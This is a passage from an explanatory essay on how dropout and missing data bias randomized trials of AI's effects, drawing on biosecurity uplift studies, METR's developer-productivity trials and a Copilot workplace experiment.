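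Coppock and colleagues tested this approach in an online experiment with 1,980 people, who read an article describing American voters as either sharply divided or looking for common ground. Ten days later, a follow-up survey asked how far apart they thought the parties' voters were, and 536 of them did not complete it. On the survey's 0-to-6 scale, the worst-case bounds on the article's effect were −1.54 to +1.71. The researchers then offered 100 randomly chosen non-responders $4 instead of the original $1, and 72 responded. Their answers narrowed the bounds to −0.34 to +0.57, and the payments totaled $288.

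Coppock and colleagues also tested the usual assumption that people who refused twice were similar to the follow-up responders. They assumed worst-case outcomes for some of these people and kept the usual assumption for the rest. The effect stopped being significant at the 10% level once 7% were worst cases. But the original estimate was barely significant at that level, so the result was fragile because the evidence was weak as well as because data were missing.

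Following up with participants who left replaces assumptions about their results with one that Coppock and colleagues call *outcome stability*, meaning that a person's result is the same whether researchers measure it on time or later. This assumption could fail if higher pay for the follow-up makes people try harder, or if a persuasive message wears off before the second survey. In an AI trial, control participants who leave can start using chatbots the next day. If they take the practical test a month later, their scores may reflect skills they learned from AI, which would make the trial's effect look smaller. The follow-up should therefore happen quickly and under the same conditions as the original test.

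### Are bounds too wide to be useful?

These are the results for the invented trial, before allowing for chance:

| Method | Effect in points | Width | People described | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare stayers | +12 | 0 | Everyone | Leavers resemble stayers in their arm |
| Worst-case bounds | −7 to +28 | 35 | Everyone | None about leavers |
| Trimming bounds | +4 to +24 | 20 | Those who would stay in either arm | AI never drives anyone out |
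| Trimming by aptitude | +8 to +24 | 16 | Those who would stay in either arm | AI never drives anyone out |
| Follow-up with worst-case bounds | +7 to +14 | 7 | Everyone | Late results match on-time ones |

Bounds can be too wide to be useful, as critics often complain, when they are worst-case bounds on outcomes such as wages or when half the participants are missing. But the single figure of +12 is more precise only because it assumes results for 35 people whom nobody tested. The researcher can report that figure with the bounds beside it if the assumption has good support, but otherwise the wide range is the honest result to report.

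Wide bounds can still be enough to make a decision. An assessor who would act only if AI raised the pass rate by 40 points could rule that out in the invented trial, even after allowing for chance. If the threshold were 8 points, the assessor could not rule it out and would have a reason to pay for follow-up. Worst-case bounds are also narrow when few participants leave. If each arm lost 2%, the bounds would be 4 points apart.

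The extremes aren't equally believable, and a tipping-point analysis helps readers judge them. The −7 requires that everyone who left the AI group would have failed and everyone who left the control group would have passed. Researchers should decide which differences are plausible before they see the results, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons to rule out an inconvenient one.

A claim that AI helps novices depends on the lower bound, which trimming raises from −7 to +4 points. A developer's safety claim that AI gives novices little help depends on the upper bound, which trimming lowers only from +28 to +24 points while leaving out a quarter of the people enrolled. In this trial, following up the people who left would support the safety claim far better, because it lowers the upper bound to +14 points and still covers everyone.

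## How has dropout affected biosecurity trials?

About a sixth of participants in the large laboratory trial left or missed too many sessions. This hardly affected the trial's main result, but it determined whether one secondary result was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues published enough counts to calculate how much dropout could have changed each result. Other biosecurity studies have been shorter or much smaller, and dropout causes different problems for them.

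### Who left the laboratory trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran the trial. Hong and colleagues report that participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol. A session counted as attended if the participant was there for at least 90% of its four hours. The per-protocol analysis included only participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished all five tasks early. A committee of three people who didn't know the arm assignments applied these criteria.

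In each arm, 64 people qualified, which excluded 12 of the 76 controls (15.8%) and 13 of the 77 people in the AI arm (16.9%). This difference is within even the What Works Clearinghouse's cautious limit. Some of the 25 excluded people quit, while others only missed too many sessions. Average attendance was 37 sessions across the whole trial and 38.9 among those who qualified, so the excluded people attended about 27 on average. Most of them had probably made a serious attempt at the tasks, although two people in the AI arm left within 48 hours.

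The trial has no missing data on its main outcome, because anyone who left early is known not to have completed the remaining tasks. Dropout did affect other measurements, including a test of nonverbal reasoning that researchers gave at the end and only 127 people took. Of the traits that Hong and colleagues examined, nonverbal reasoning was the only one that clearly predicted success at cell culture, the task of growing human cells over several generations. A participant who scored one standard deviation higher had about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding. If participants had taken the test on the first day, researchers could have checked whether the novices who left one arm had lower scores than those who left the other, and weighted the results if so.

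Biology experience is a poorer substitute, but nearly everyone reported theirs in a survey during the fifth session. The published averages imply that the excluded people in the AI arm scored about 7 on a 30-point scale, compared with 4.6 for those who qualified. In the control arm, the averages were about 5 and 4.3. The AI arm may therefore have lost some of its more experienced members. But only 20 of the excluded people answered the survey, and experience did not predict success at cell culture, so the loss probably made little difference to the results.

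### A result that depends on who is counted

AI appeared to help most with cell culture. In their main analysis, Hong and colleagues counted people as failures if they quit before succeeding. Their per-protocol analysis left out the 25 people who didn't meet the attendance rule.

| | AI arm succeeded | Control arm succeeded | Difference in points (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | +13.6 (−1.8 to +28.1) | 0.059 |
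| Met the attendance rule | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | +17.2 (+1.5 to +31.8) | 0.025 |
| Did not meet it | 2 of 13 (15%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | −1.3 | – |

The first P-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05 and the second is below it. A reader who sees only one of them might therefore draw a different conclusion about whether the trial found an effect on cell culture than a reader who sees only the other, even though the two analyses share 128 participants and give similar estimates. One more success among the 13 excluded people in the AI arm would have lowered the first P-value to about 0.04.

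Whether these results cross the significance threshold deserves little weight. The tests were one-sided, designed to detect only a benefit from AI. A two-sided test would roughly double the per-protocol P-value, to about 0.05. Hong and colleagues also tested four individual tasks as secondary outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, reasoning that each task involves a distinct skill. If they had divided the threshold by four, a common and rather strict correction, the per-protocol result would not have been significant.

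The per-protocol difference is larger mainly because the excluded people rarely succeeded in either arm. Adding a group with a success rate of about 16% to both arms brings the two rates closer together but has much less effect on their ratio, which is 1.25 for everyone and 1.28 under the attendance rule. When both arms lose the same share of people, counting them as failures shrinks the percentage-point difference but leaves the ratio almost unchanged. Uplift studies with substantial dropout should therefore report both the difference and the ratio.

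Four of the excluded people succeeded anyway, so full attendance could have changed the outcomes of only the other 11 in the AI arm and 10 in the control arm. The figures below show how much those 21 people could have changed the trial's result. They are a new calculation from the published counts, using the worst-case method from the previous section.

| What the 21 people would have done | AI arm | Control arm | Difference in points |
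|---|---|---|---|
| All failed | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.6 |
| Succeeded as often as the qualifying people in their arm | 80.2% | 63.5% | +16.7 |
| AI arm all failed, control arm all succeeded | 68.8% | 68.4% | +0.4 |
| AI arm all succeeded, control arm all failed | 83.1% | 55.3% | +27.9 |

The difference stays positive even in the least favourable case, so poor attendance alone could not have reversed the observed advantage on this task. It could have reduced the advantage to almost nothing, but only if all 10 controls with poor attendance had succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the controls who attended regularly. Chance is a bigger concern than dropout, and allowing for both, the difference ranges from about −14 to +42 points.

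Non-compliance in the control arm probably reduced the measured effect only slightly. The trial blocked AI tools on the control arm's devices. In a survey at the end of the study or on leaving, 65 of the 76 controls said they had never used AI during the study, two said they had used it once, and two said they had used it in up to a quarter of sessions. Excluding those four did not change any conclusion. The other seven did not answer because they had withdrawn or could not be reached, so attrition also weakened the check for non-compliance. The complier average effect on cell culture is about 15 points if none of the seven used AI and about 16 if all of them did. These figures treat occasional use as full use, which exaggerates the correction.

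### What censoring assumes

Hong and colleagues also measured how long participants took to succeed. They had no such time for participants who left without succeeding, so they used *right-censoring*, a standard method in survival analysis. It counts these participants among the people still trying only until the day they leave.

Suppose ten novices start a task. Two succeed in week 3, another two leave in week 4, and three of the remaining six succeed in week 6. If leavers count as failures, the success rate is 5 out of 10, or 50%. The censored calculation works in steps:

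1. After week 3, 8 of 10 people have not succeeded (80%).
2. In week 6, half of the six people still trying succeed, so half remain without success.
3. The share without success at the end is 80% × 50% = 40%, which makes the success rate 60%.

The method in effect counts the two leavers as one success between them, because half of those still trying went on to succeed. It assumes that leavers would have done as well from then on as the people still trying in their arm. This overestimates the chances of someone who leaves because her cells keep dying, and underestimates those of a capable student who leaves for a better job. The trial also had to censor everyone still trying on the last day, but this does not bias the results because the closing date did not depend on how anyone was doing.

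For cell culture, participants went an average of 33.3 days without success in the AI arm and 39.3 days in the control arm over the roughly 53 days of the analysis, a difference of 6 days (95% confidence interval 1 to 11 days). These averages include people who never succeeded, and there were fewer of them in the AI arm, so the difference doesn't show how much faster successful participants were with AI.

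The censored analysis estimates what would have happened if nobody had quit. This estimate is closer than the main analysis to what a misuse assessment is meant to measure, but it depends on an untestable assumption about the participants who quit. Dropout was similar in the two arms, so the assumption would have to fail differently in each arm to create much of a false difference between them. If the assumption is wrong, both arms could still look faster than they would have been without dropout.

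### Nine successes and 25 exclusions

The trial's main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the control arm (6.6%) did so. The per-protocol difference of −1.56 percentage points corresponds to 4 of 64 and 5 of 64, so none of the 25 excluded people completed all three. Excluding them raises both rates by about one point and barely changes the difference between the arms.

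The main result is less stable than it appears. It rests on nine successes, with 25 people whose results might have been different, compared with 95 successes and 21 such people in the cell culture analysis. Each success moves an arm's rate by 1.3 points, which is large when the rates are around 6%. Active Site acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

The worst-case bounds on the effect of AI run from −17.2 to +15.5 percentage points. These extremes are not believable, because they require everyone excluded from one arm to finish, when only 7% of regular attenders did. But much less extreme assumptions are enough to change the sign of the effect. If two of the 13 people excluded from the AI arm would have finished, that arm's rate would have been 7.8%, and AI would have appeared to help slightly instead of slightly hurting. If each of the 13 had the same 6.25%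 chance of finishing as the regular attenders in that arm, the probability of at least two finishing would be about one in five.

The finding of no statistically significant benefit is more secure. Even if no one else in the control arm had succeeded, nine of the 13 would have had to finish for the AI arm's advantage to be significant on the one-sided test. Dropout can't plausibly explain why the trial didn't find a large effect on the main outcome.

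The result was imprecise mainly because the tasks proved much harder than expected, not because people dropped out. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which required about 150 people. They aimed to enroll 160 to allow for attrition and got 153. If the 25 excluded people had succeeded as often as everyone else, the trial would have had about 11 successes instead of nine. With so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

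Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress by dividing four of the tasks into 22 steps and recording the furthest step each participant reached. Twenty-one of the steps were reached by more people in the AI arm than in the control arm. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. This analysis counts the progress participants made before dropping out, so it distinguishes people who almost finished from those who never started.

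Counting participants who dropped out as failures assumes that they would have got no further had they stayed. This is hardest to defend for the last task, measuring the amount of RNA in a sample, because participants could not start it until session 23. Anyone who left before then counts as having failed it without having had a chance to try.

For a safety assessment, the upper limit of the effect matters most. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 2.6. Because this is a ratio and the arms lost similar shares of people, counting quitters as failures probably didn't lower the estimate much, unless the people who quit were the ones AI would have helped most. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier systems, partly because users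 and tools will improve.

### When people choose their tasks and when to stop

Many uplift studies, including those that OpenAI and RAND published in 2024, use written or computer-based exercises. Some of these exercises take only hours, which leaves less time for participants to drop out. But participants can abandon individual tasks without leaving the study, and abandoned tasks may be harder to count than dropouts.

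The study by Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, had 57 participants. It found that chatbots multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16, which raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The participants did two kinds of work:

- Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and not having it.
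- Another 47 people with scientific and programming experience typically did one long task each. The study randomly assigned them to work with or without AI.

The first group chose tasks from a shared spreadsheet that also gave the starting condition, and worked on whichever question set had the fewest completed tasks. This kept the sets balanced but may have made abandoned tasks less visible, because participants would continue until the set had enough completed ones. If someone gives up on a hard question without AI and an easier one replaces it, the control results will look too good. In describing its methods, the paper doesn't report how many people left or how many tasks were started but never submitted.

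The other published counts don't resolve this. Zhang and colleagues report the shares of participants who showed certain behaviours, such as expressing frustration, and say these are based on 57 people. But the shares fit totals of 68 without AI and 77 with it, and both exceed 57, so they can't be counts of individuals. The totals may count the same person once for each set of questions they worked on.

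Alternating participants between conditions gives some protection against bias from dropout. Someone who quits after 20 questions has answered about ten with AI and ten without, so quitting removes similar amounts of data from both conditions. In the laboratory trial, each person who left affected only one arm. The long tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study also lack this protection. About 15 people did each task, so if the groups were roughly equal, losing one person would remove about an eighth of a group.

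Participants could also end a task before time ran out if they judged that they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint. Stopping early affects a misuse assessment much as attrition does, though it isn't attrition because the participant still submitted an answer. People without AI may get stuck and stop sooner, whereas a determined person would carry on. Participants earned $28 or $50 an hour, and most of those doing the written tasks had no performance incentives. Zhang and colleagues argue that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persist.

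Every half hour, participants had to submit their best guess and say how confident they were, so an answer exists even if someone later abandoned the task. These records also suggest that stopping early did little to lower the control group's scores, which stayed mostly flat over time. Scores with AI improved on most sets of questions.

Dropout is very unlikely to explain the whole difference between 5% accuracy without AI and 17% with it, though unreported dropout could have changed the size of the effect. Suppose that AI made no difference and the true accuracy was 17% in both conditions. To bring the controls down to 5%, people would have had to abandon about 13 of every 100 control tasks, all of which they would have got right. If the true accuracy was 5% in both conditions, about 71 of every 100 tasks done with AI would have had to go missing, all of them failures.

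### A pilot that kept all ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein, a task that takes about three days. Five employees, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT and the internet, while the other five could use only the internet. Each participant could make two attempts.

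| | With ChatGPT | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed them within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tests confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The paper lists results for each of the ten participants, but many daily results are missing because someone who failed on one day usually couldn't continue to the next. The first-attempt success rate on the third day was 100% in both groups, but this covers only the three people with ChatGPT and the one person without it who had passed the first two days. A study that reported only the final stage would show no difference between the groups, even though most of the control group had already failed.

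Romero-Severson and colleagues had an expert help participants who got stuck, which let each person attempt as much of the task as possible. But this help also made the control group more successful than it would have been with the internet alone, and the researchers acknowledge that it makes the task's difficulty hard to judge. Preventing dropout this way can hide an effect of AI, because the expert gives some of the help that the chatbot would have given.

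With five people in each group, only a difference of four or more people would have been significant in a one-sided test. The difference on the first attempt was two.

### Should uplift studies test hypotheses?

Running the pilot convinced Romero-Severson and colleagues that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too difficult to measure. They would rather record in detail what participants do at each stage, including their mistakes and how they use the AI. They also think that decisions about AI do not currently depend on a single yes-or-no answer.

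Their observations support the case for description. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. No significance test would have detected this error, which suggests that a possible safeguard is to have AI systems refuse to give specific instructions for operating laboratory equipment. The laboratory trial also provides some support. Its record of participants' steps was much more informative than its main test (P = 0.759), and the cell culture result shows how small the difference may be between a "significant" finding and a nonsignificant one.

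Randomising many people can account for the differences between them, so those differences don't justify giving up on statistical inference. With five people per group, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT helped or whether the three people who succeeded at once were more capable. Describing what participants did doesn't avoid this problem. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that their results are consistent with AI raising people's skills, which is still an inference from comparing groups, but without a margin of error. Dropout can also bias detailed records, since the people who stay longest provide most of the observations.

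Large trials can change people's minds in a way that a pilot can't. In a post for METR, a co-author of the laboratory trial writes that its result surprised most experts and forecasters, and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The trial also established how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. That baseline will make a later finding, such as a 15-point gain, easier to interpret. The post is not a neutral source on the value of such trials, but experts and forecasters had made predictions that the trial could contradict. According to Hong and colleagues, those surveyed had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

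Some decisions do depend on a threshold. Anthropic ran its own trials with novices before releasing Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. Zhang and colleagues report that these trials found notable gains on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, and that this contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. To decide whether such evidence is strong enough to act on, a developer needs some measure of uncertainty.

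Researchers can resolve much of the dispute by reporting estimates with intervals instead of only testing for significance. An interval shows which effects the data can't rule out, and researchers can widen it to allow for dropout. They can also publish detailed observations alongside it.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also propose a rule for sample size based on quitting. They suggest that the AI group should be about as large as 1 divided by the probability that a real attacker would give up after a recent failure. A dedicated attacker with a 1% chance of giving up would require at least 100 people, while one with a 20% chance would require only five. The rule rightly connects the study to a particular kind of attacker, but it uses the wrong probability. The number of people needed to observe a rare success depends on how often people succeed, not on how often they quit. If one person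 in 100 succeeds, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including a success, and a 95% chance requires about 300. Recruiting more volunteers also doesn't make them as persistent as a dedicated attacker.

Cost and time limit how many large trials can be run. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to the METR post, and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The post proposes running about two large trials a year and using the results to help validate the quicker tests that developers run on each model. Romero-Severson and colleagues agree that trials can't cover every release, and suggest that a group of institutions could run large trials and turn the findings into cheaper automated tests.

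For now, many decisions will rest on small studies, where dropout matters most. Zhang and colleagues cite samples of eight to ten people as an example from earlier uplift studies. If three of five people in an AI group would succeed, the success rate is 60%. Excluding one person who leaves raises the rate to 75% if she would have failed and lowers it to 50% if she would have succeeded. A developer using such a study to choose safeguards would need to know that she left and how she was doing at the time.

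## How has dropout affected trials of AI at work?

Trials of AI at work usually measure how long a task takes or how good the result is. The large laboratory trial counted people who quit as failures, but that works poorly for these outcomes because an abandoned task has no completion time and may leave nothing to score. The best-known examples are METR's two trials of AI and programming, where much of the missing data came from missing tasks rather than from people dropping out.

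### METR's first trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. Every developer therefore worked under both conditions, unlike in the company trials of GitHub Copilot.

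The 136 tasks that the developers finished with AI allowed took 19% longer than the 110 they finished without it, after adjustment for predicted difficulty (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%.

METR asked developers to commit to finishing every task, whether or not they were allowed to use AI for it. Otherwise they might have skipped hard tasks when they couldn't use AI, which would have left mostly easy tasks in the no-AI arm and made AI look slow. Three developers still left 7 no-AI tasks unfinished, and four left 6 AI tasks unfinished. Developers also dropped 24 tasks on purpose, including 11 that proved too hard, 5 that no longer mattered and 3 that someone else had done. In total, 37 of 283 tasks (13%) have no completion time.

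Becker and colleagues concluded that dropout was unlikely to explain the slowdown. Among developers who left no task unfinished, tasks still took 21% longer with AI. If unfinished no-AI tasks had caused the slowdown, it should have shrunk among developers who finished all their no-AI tasks, but it was 42%. With so few developers, the jump from 21% to 42% mostly reflects noise. These comparisons also seem to cover only the 13 tasks that developers failed to finish, not the 24 they dropped deliberately. For the dropped tasks, the researchers asked developers about their reasons and reviewed the tasks by hand, and found no link to whether AI was allowed.

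The paper's discussion of the 24 dropped tasks doesn't give the number in each arm. Of the remaining tasks, 142 were assigned to AI and 117 to no AI. A fair coin would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight, so chance could easily explain it. But uneven dropout could also explain it, since the arms would have started with 142 and 141 tasks if all 24 dropped tasks had been in the no-AI arm.

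Even then, the missing tasks would have to be extreme to explain the whole slowdown. A tipping-point calculation from the published figures shows that the 24 tasks would have had to take about 2.6 times as long as finished no-AI tasks with the same predicted time. If only the 11 "too hard" tasks were unusual, they would have had to average more than eight times as long. One participant wrote that a task he had expected to take half an hour took over four hours, so overruns of that size happen, but 11 in one arm is implausible. The result's statistical significance is much more fragile, and could disappear if all 24 were no-AI tasks that would have taken just 12% longer than similar finished ones.

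Some finished tasks also lacked a full completion time. This time included any changes a developer made after another programmer reviewed the code, but 27 tasks had not been through review when the study ended. The main analysis gave these tasks the average post-review time in their arm, which was 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. To test this assumption, Becker and colleagues gave the unreviewed tasks in one arm an hour of post-review time and those in the other arm none, then reversed the two. The slowdown was 14% in one case and 23% in the other.

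The selection of tasks before randomisation may have mattered more than dropout. One participant later wrote that he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects because they were hard to describe in advance, though he thought AI might have helped more with those. METR's request for tasks of at most two hours would also have excluded many such projects. The slowdown may therefore not apply to the work developers left out.

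### METR's second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks.

| | First trial | Second trial, returning developers | Second trial, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time when AI was allowed | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| 95% confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

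METR considers the new data an unreliable guide to AI's effect. By late 2025, many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out much of a task on their own, and more developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. The lower pay probably put off others. Taken at face value, the data show that AI had gone from slowing developers down to speeding them up, although both new results are also consistent with no effect.

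Developers who did join became more selective about the tasks they submitted. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

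The +19% and −18% figures also come from different groups, because six of the original 16 developers are missing from the second. If the most enthusiastic AI users stayed away, the improvement for the whole group could have been larger. Comparing the same 10 developers in both trials would remove this problem, but the result would be very uncertain with so few people.

### Tasks withheld and tasks abandoned

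Participants can remove hard tasks from the data by withholding them or by abandoning them, but the two affect the result differently. Suppose a trial assigns five easy and five hard tasks to each arm. An easy task takes 2 hours without AI and 1.5 with it, and a hard one takes 10 hours without AI and 4 with it.

| | Average time without AI | Average time with AI | Apparent time saving |
|---|---|---|---|
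| Developers submit and finish every task | 6 hours | 2.75 hours | 54% |
| Developers never submit the hard tasks | 2 hours | 1.5 hours | 25% |
| Developers abandon four hard no-AI tasks | 3.33 hours | 2.75 hours | 18% |
| Developers abandon all five hard no-AI tasks | 2 hours | 2.75 hours | AI appears 38% slower |

If developers withhold the hard tasks, the trial correctly estimates AI's effect on the easy ones, a 25% saving. That figure is misleading only if someone applies it to all of a developer's work. If developers instead abandon four hard tasks after learning that they can't use AI, the trial estimates an 18% saving, which isn't correct for any set of tasks. It is lower than the saving on both easy tasks (25%) and hard tasks (60%) because the AI arm now contains many more hard tasks than the no-AI arm.

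Adjusting for predicted times can correct part of this bias. METR's first trial used a regression that in effect compares tasks with similar predicted times and averages the percentage savings. On the example's complete data, this method gives a saving of 45% instead of 54%, because it doesn't give longer tasks more weight. After developers abandon four hard no-AI tasks, it gives 36%. If they abandon all five, there are no hard no-AI tasks left for comparison, so it gives 25%, the correct saving for easy tasks. If developers predicted which tasks would be hard, the adjustment therefore keeps the estimate from falling below the true saving on the kind of task where AI helps least. It can't do this if they abandon tasks that turn out harder than predicted.

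Researchers can count abandoned tasks if they record every assignment, but they can't count withheld tasks unless developers are willing to list them. METR judged abandonment to be the less severe problem in its second trial. That may be right if abandonment was rare, but METR's account doesn't include the number of unfinished tasks in each arm.

### Is the second trial's result a lower bound?

METR argues that its second estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds up these developers. The trial is missing the people and tasks that developers expected AI to help most, so including them should raise the average speedup.

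That argument depends on developers knowing where AI helps. In the first trial they were wrong about whether it helped at all, but they might still be able to tell which tasks benefit more. Data from the second trial weakly support this. An outside analyst found that AI cut time by about 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. But the analyst chose the one-hour cut-off after trying others, and gave no margin of error.

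If developers are right, even a modest amount of withheld work could matter a lot. Suppose AI cuts withheld tasks from 20 hours to 2, a saving of 90%. METR didn't measure what share of developers' work these tasks make up, so the shares here are invented.

| Withheld tasks as a share of working time without AI | Overall saving, new developers | Overall saving, returning developers |
|---|---|---|
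| None | 4% | 18% |
| 10% | 13% | 25% |
| 20% | 21% | 32% |

METR believes withholding affects only a minority of tasks, which would limit the bias. The table doesn't include developers who refused to take part, and they may be the heaviest users of AI.

Abandoned no-AI tasks would usually also make AI look less helpful than it is. If a tenth of the no-AI tasks went missing, and these would have taken twice as long as finished tasks with the same predicted time, the estimate for new developers would change from −4% to about −10%. But abandonment can also make AI look better than it is. The developer who finished no tasks without AI may have finished some with it. If this person generally works faster than predicted, those tasks lower the AI arm's average with nothing to balance them in the other arm. Leaving out all of that developer's tasks would avoid the problem, because METR randomised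 each developer's tasks separately, but the result would then describe only the other 56 developers.

Task times became harder to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Some told METR that they found it difficult to say how long the original task had taken. Their estimates could make AI look too slow if they counted the whole wait, or too fast if they left out the time spent checking the agent's work. Some developers also reported that the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI, so work finished faster might not have been equivalent.

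It also matters which measure of AI's benefit the result is supposed to be a lower bound on. In a note on task choice, METR (2026) distinguishes three. Suppose an engineer spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pieces of code. AI halves the time each piece of code takes, so the engineer now writes eight in those four hours.

- The old day's work would have taken 8 hours without AI and takes 6 with it, a gain of 33%.
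- The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI and takes 8 with it, a gain of 50%.
- The gain in the *value* of the work lies between these figures, because the extra code is useful but the engineer didn't consider it worth writing before AI made it cheap.

This ordering assumes that people choose tasks sensibly and know how much AI helps with each. The tasks in METR's trials probably fall somewhere between a day's work before AI and a day's work with it. Developers knew they might have to do each task without AI, which discouraged them from submitting work that only AI makes worthwhile, but some said they had begun choosing tasks that suit agents. METR's estimate is therefore more convincing as a lower bound on the time AI saves on developers' current work than as a lower bound on the value it adds.

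Chance also makes the estimates uncertain. Selection may have pushed them down, but both intervals include a 9% slowdown on the submitted tasks. METR's conclusion that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before seems reasonable, but it relies partly on conversations with participants. METR calls the trial "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

### Later evidence from METR

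Surveys don't require participants to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question.

These figures are far higher than the second trial's savings of 4% and 18%. Part of the gap may come from better tools and from the survey's inclusion of tasks people do only because AI makes them quick. But developers in the first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR also found that its own staff, who know about that result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey.

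The survey also has a selection problem. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to do so. The survey also had no randomly assigned comparison group, so even if everyone had responded, it would show only what people believe about AI's effect.

A newer pilot, described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so no one had to work without AI. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same task, which was to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

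Because everyone has the same task, participants can't hold back tasks that suit AI. AI enthusiasts also have less reason to refuse to take part. But the pilot measures a newer model's advantage over an older one, so it can't show whether the second trial underestimated the benefit of having AI at all. Participants might also give up more often with the weaker model, so researchers using this design still need to track who finishes.

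### An office experiment with many missing documents

Dropout can differ between arms even when everyone has AI. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of using Microsoft's Copilot assistant among 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Both arms had Copilot, so the experiment measured the effect of instructions and training, not of access to AI.

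The Microsoft researchers put the employees in 194 pairs and randomly assigned half of the pairs to each arm. Each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI. Control pairs could work however they liked, while treated pairs had to meet by video, discuss the plan and ask Copilot to draft it from the transcript. The control arm then received standard Copilot training, and the treated arm received training that presented AI as a "thought partner". After the training, everyone worked alone on a response to concerns about AI. Many people produced nothing, especially in the treated arm.

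| | Control arm | Treated arm |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with no joint document | 4 of 97 (4.1%) | 26 of 97 (26.8%) |
| People with no individual document | 71 of 194 (36.6%) | 107 of 194 (55.2%) |

The required procedure probably caused most of the difference for the joint document. Some pairs couldn't connect by video, and those who did had less time left to write. Even among the 62 treated pairs that produced a document and whose behaviour the researchers could classify, only 22 met and used Copilot together as instructed. 23 couldn't meet, and 17 met but used Copilot separately.

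The reasons are less clear for the individual document. It was the last exercise of a training day, so some people left before or during it, and others stayed but didn't submit in time. Treated participants had also just done the more demanding pair exercise, and Farach and colleagues suggest that fatigue or frustration may have carried over. If so, the missing individual documents are partly an effect of the first task, not of the thought-partner training.

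An AI model graded the documents. Farach and colleagues describe their main comparison as intention-to-treat, but it leaves out missing documents. They also calculated trimming bounds. The last column here is a new calculation that scores every missing document as zero.

| Treated arm minus control arm | Documents produced | Trimming bounds | Missing documents count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint document, score out of 22 | −5.0 | −7.0 to −3.3 | −7.2 |
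| Individual document, score out of 20 | +0.8 | −1.6 to +1.9 | −2.9 |
| Individual documents with full marks | +15 points | −10 to +31 points | −5 points |

The harm to joint documents remains after trimming, with bounds that stay below zero even after allowing for chance. The bounds assume that the required procedure never helped a pair to finish, but there can't be many exceptions because only 4.1% of control pairs failed to produce a document. Missing documents also matter to an organisation considering the procedure, and including them as zeros increases the loss from 5.0 to 7.2 points.

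The apparent benefit of the thought-partner training is not robust to differences in dropout. Among people who submitted a document, 77.0% of the treated arm and 61.8% of the control arm got full marks, a statistically significant difference. But the control arm retained more people, so the researchers had to trim 36 of its 123 documents to equalise retention. The control arm's rate falls to 46% if all 36 had full marks and rises to 87% if none did, so the training could look either very helpful or harmful.

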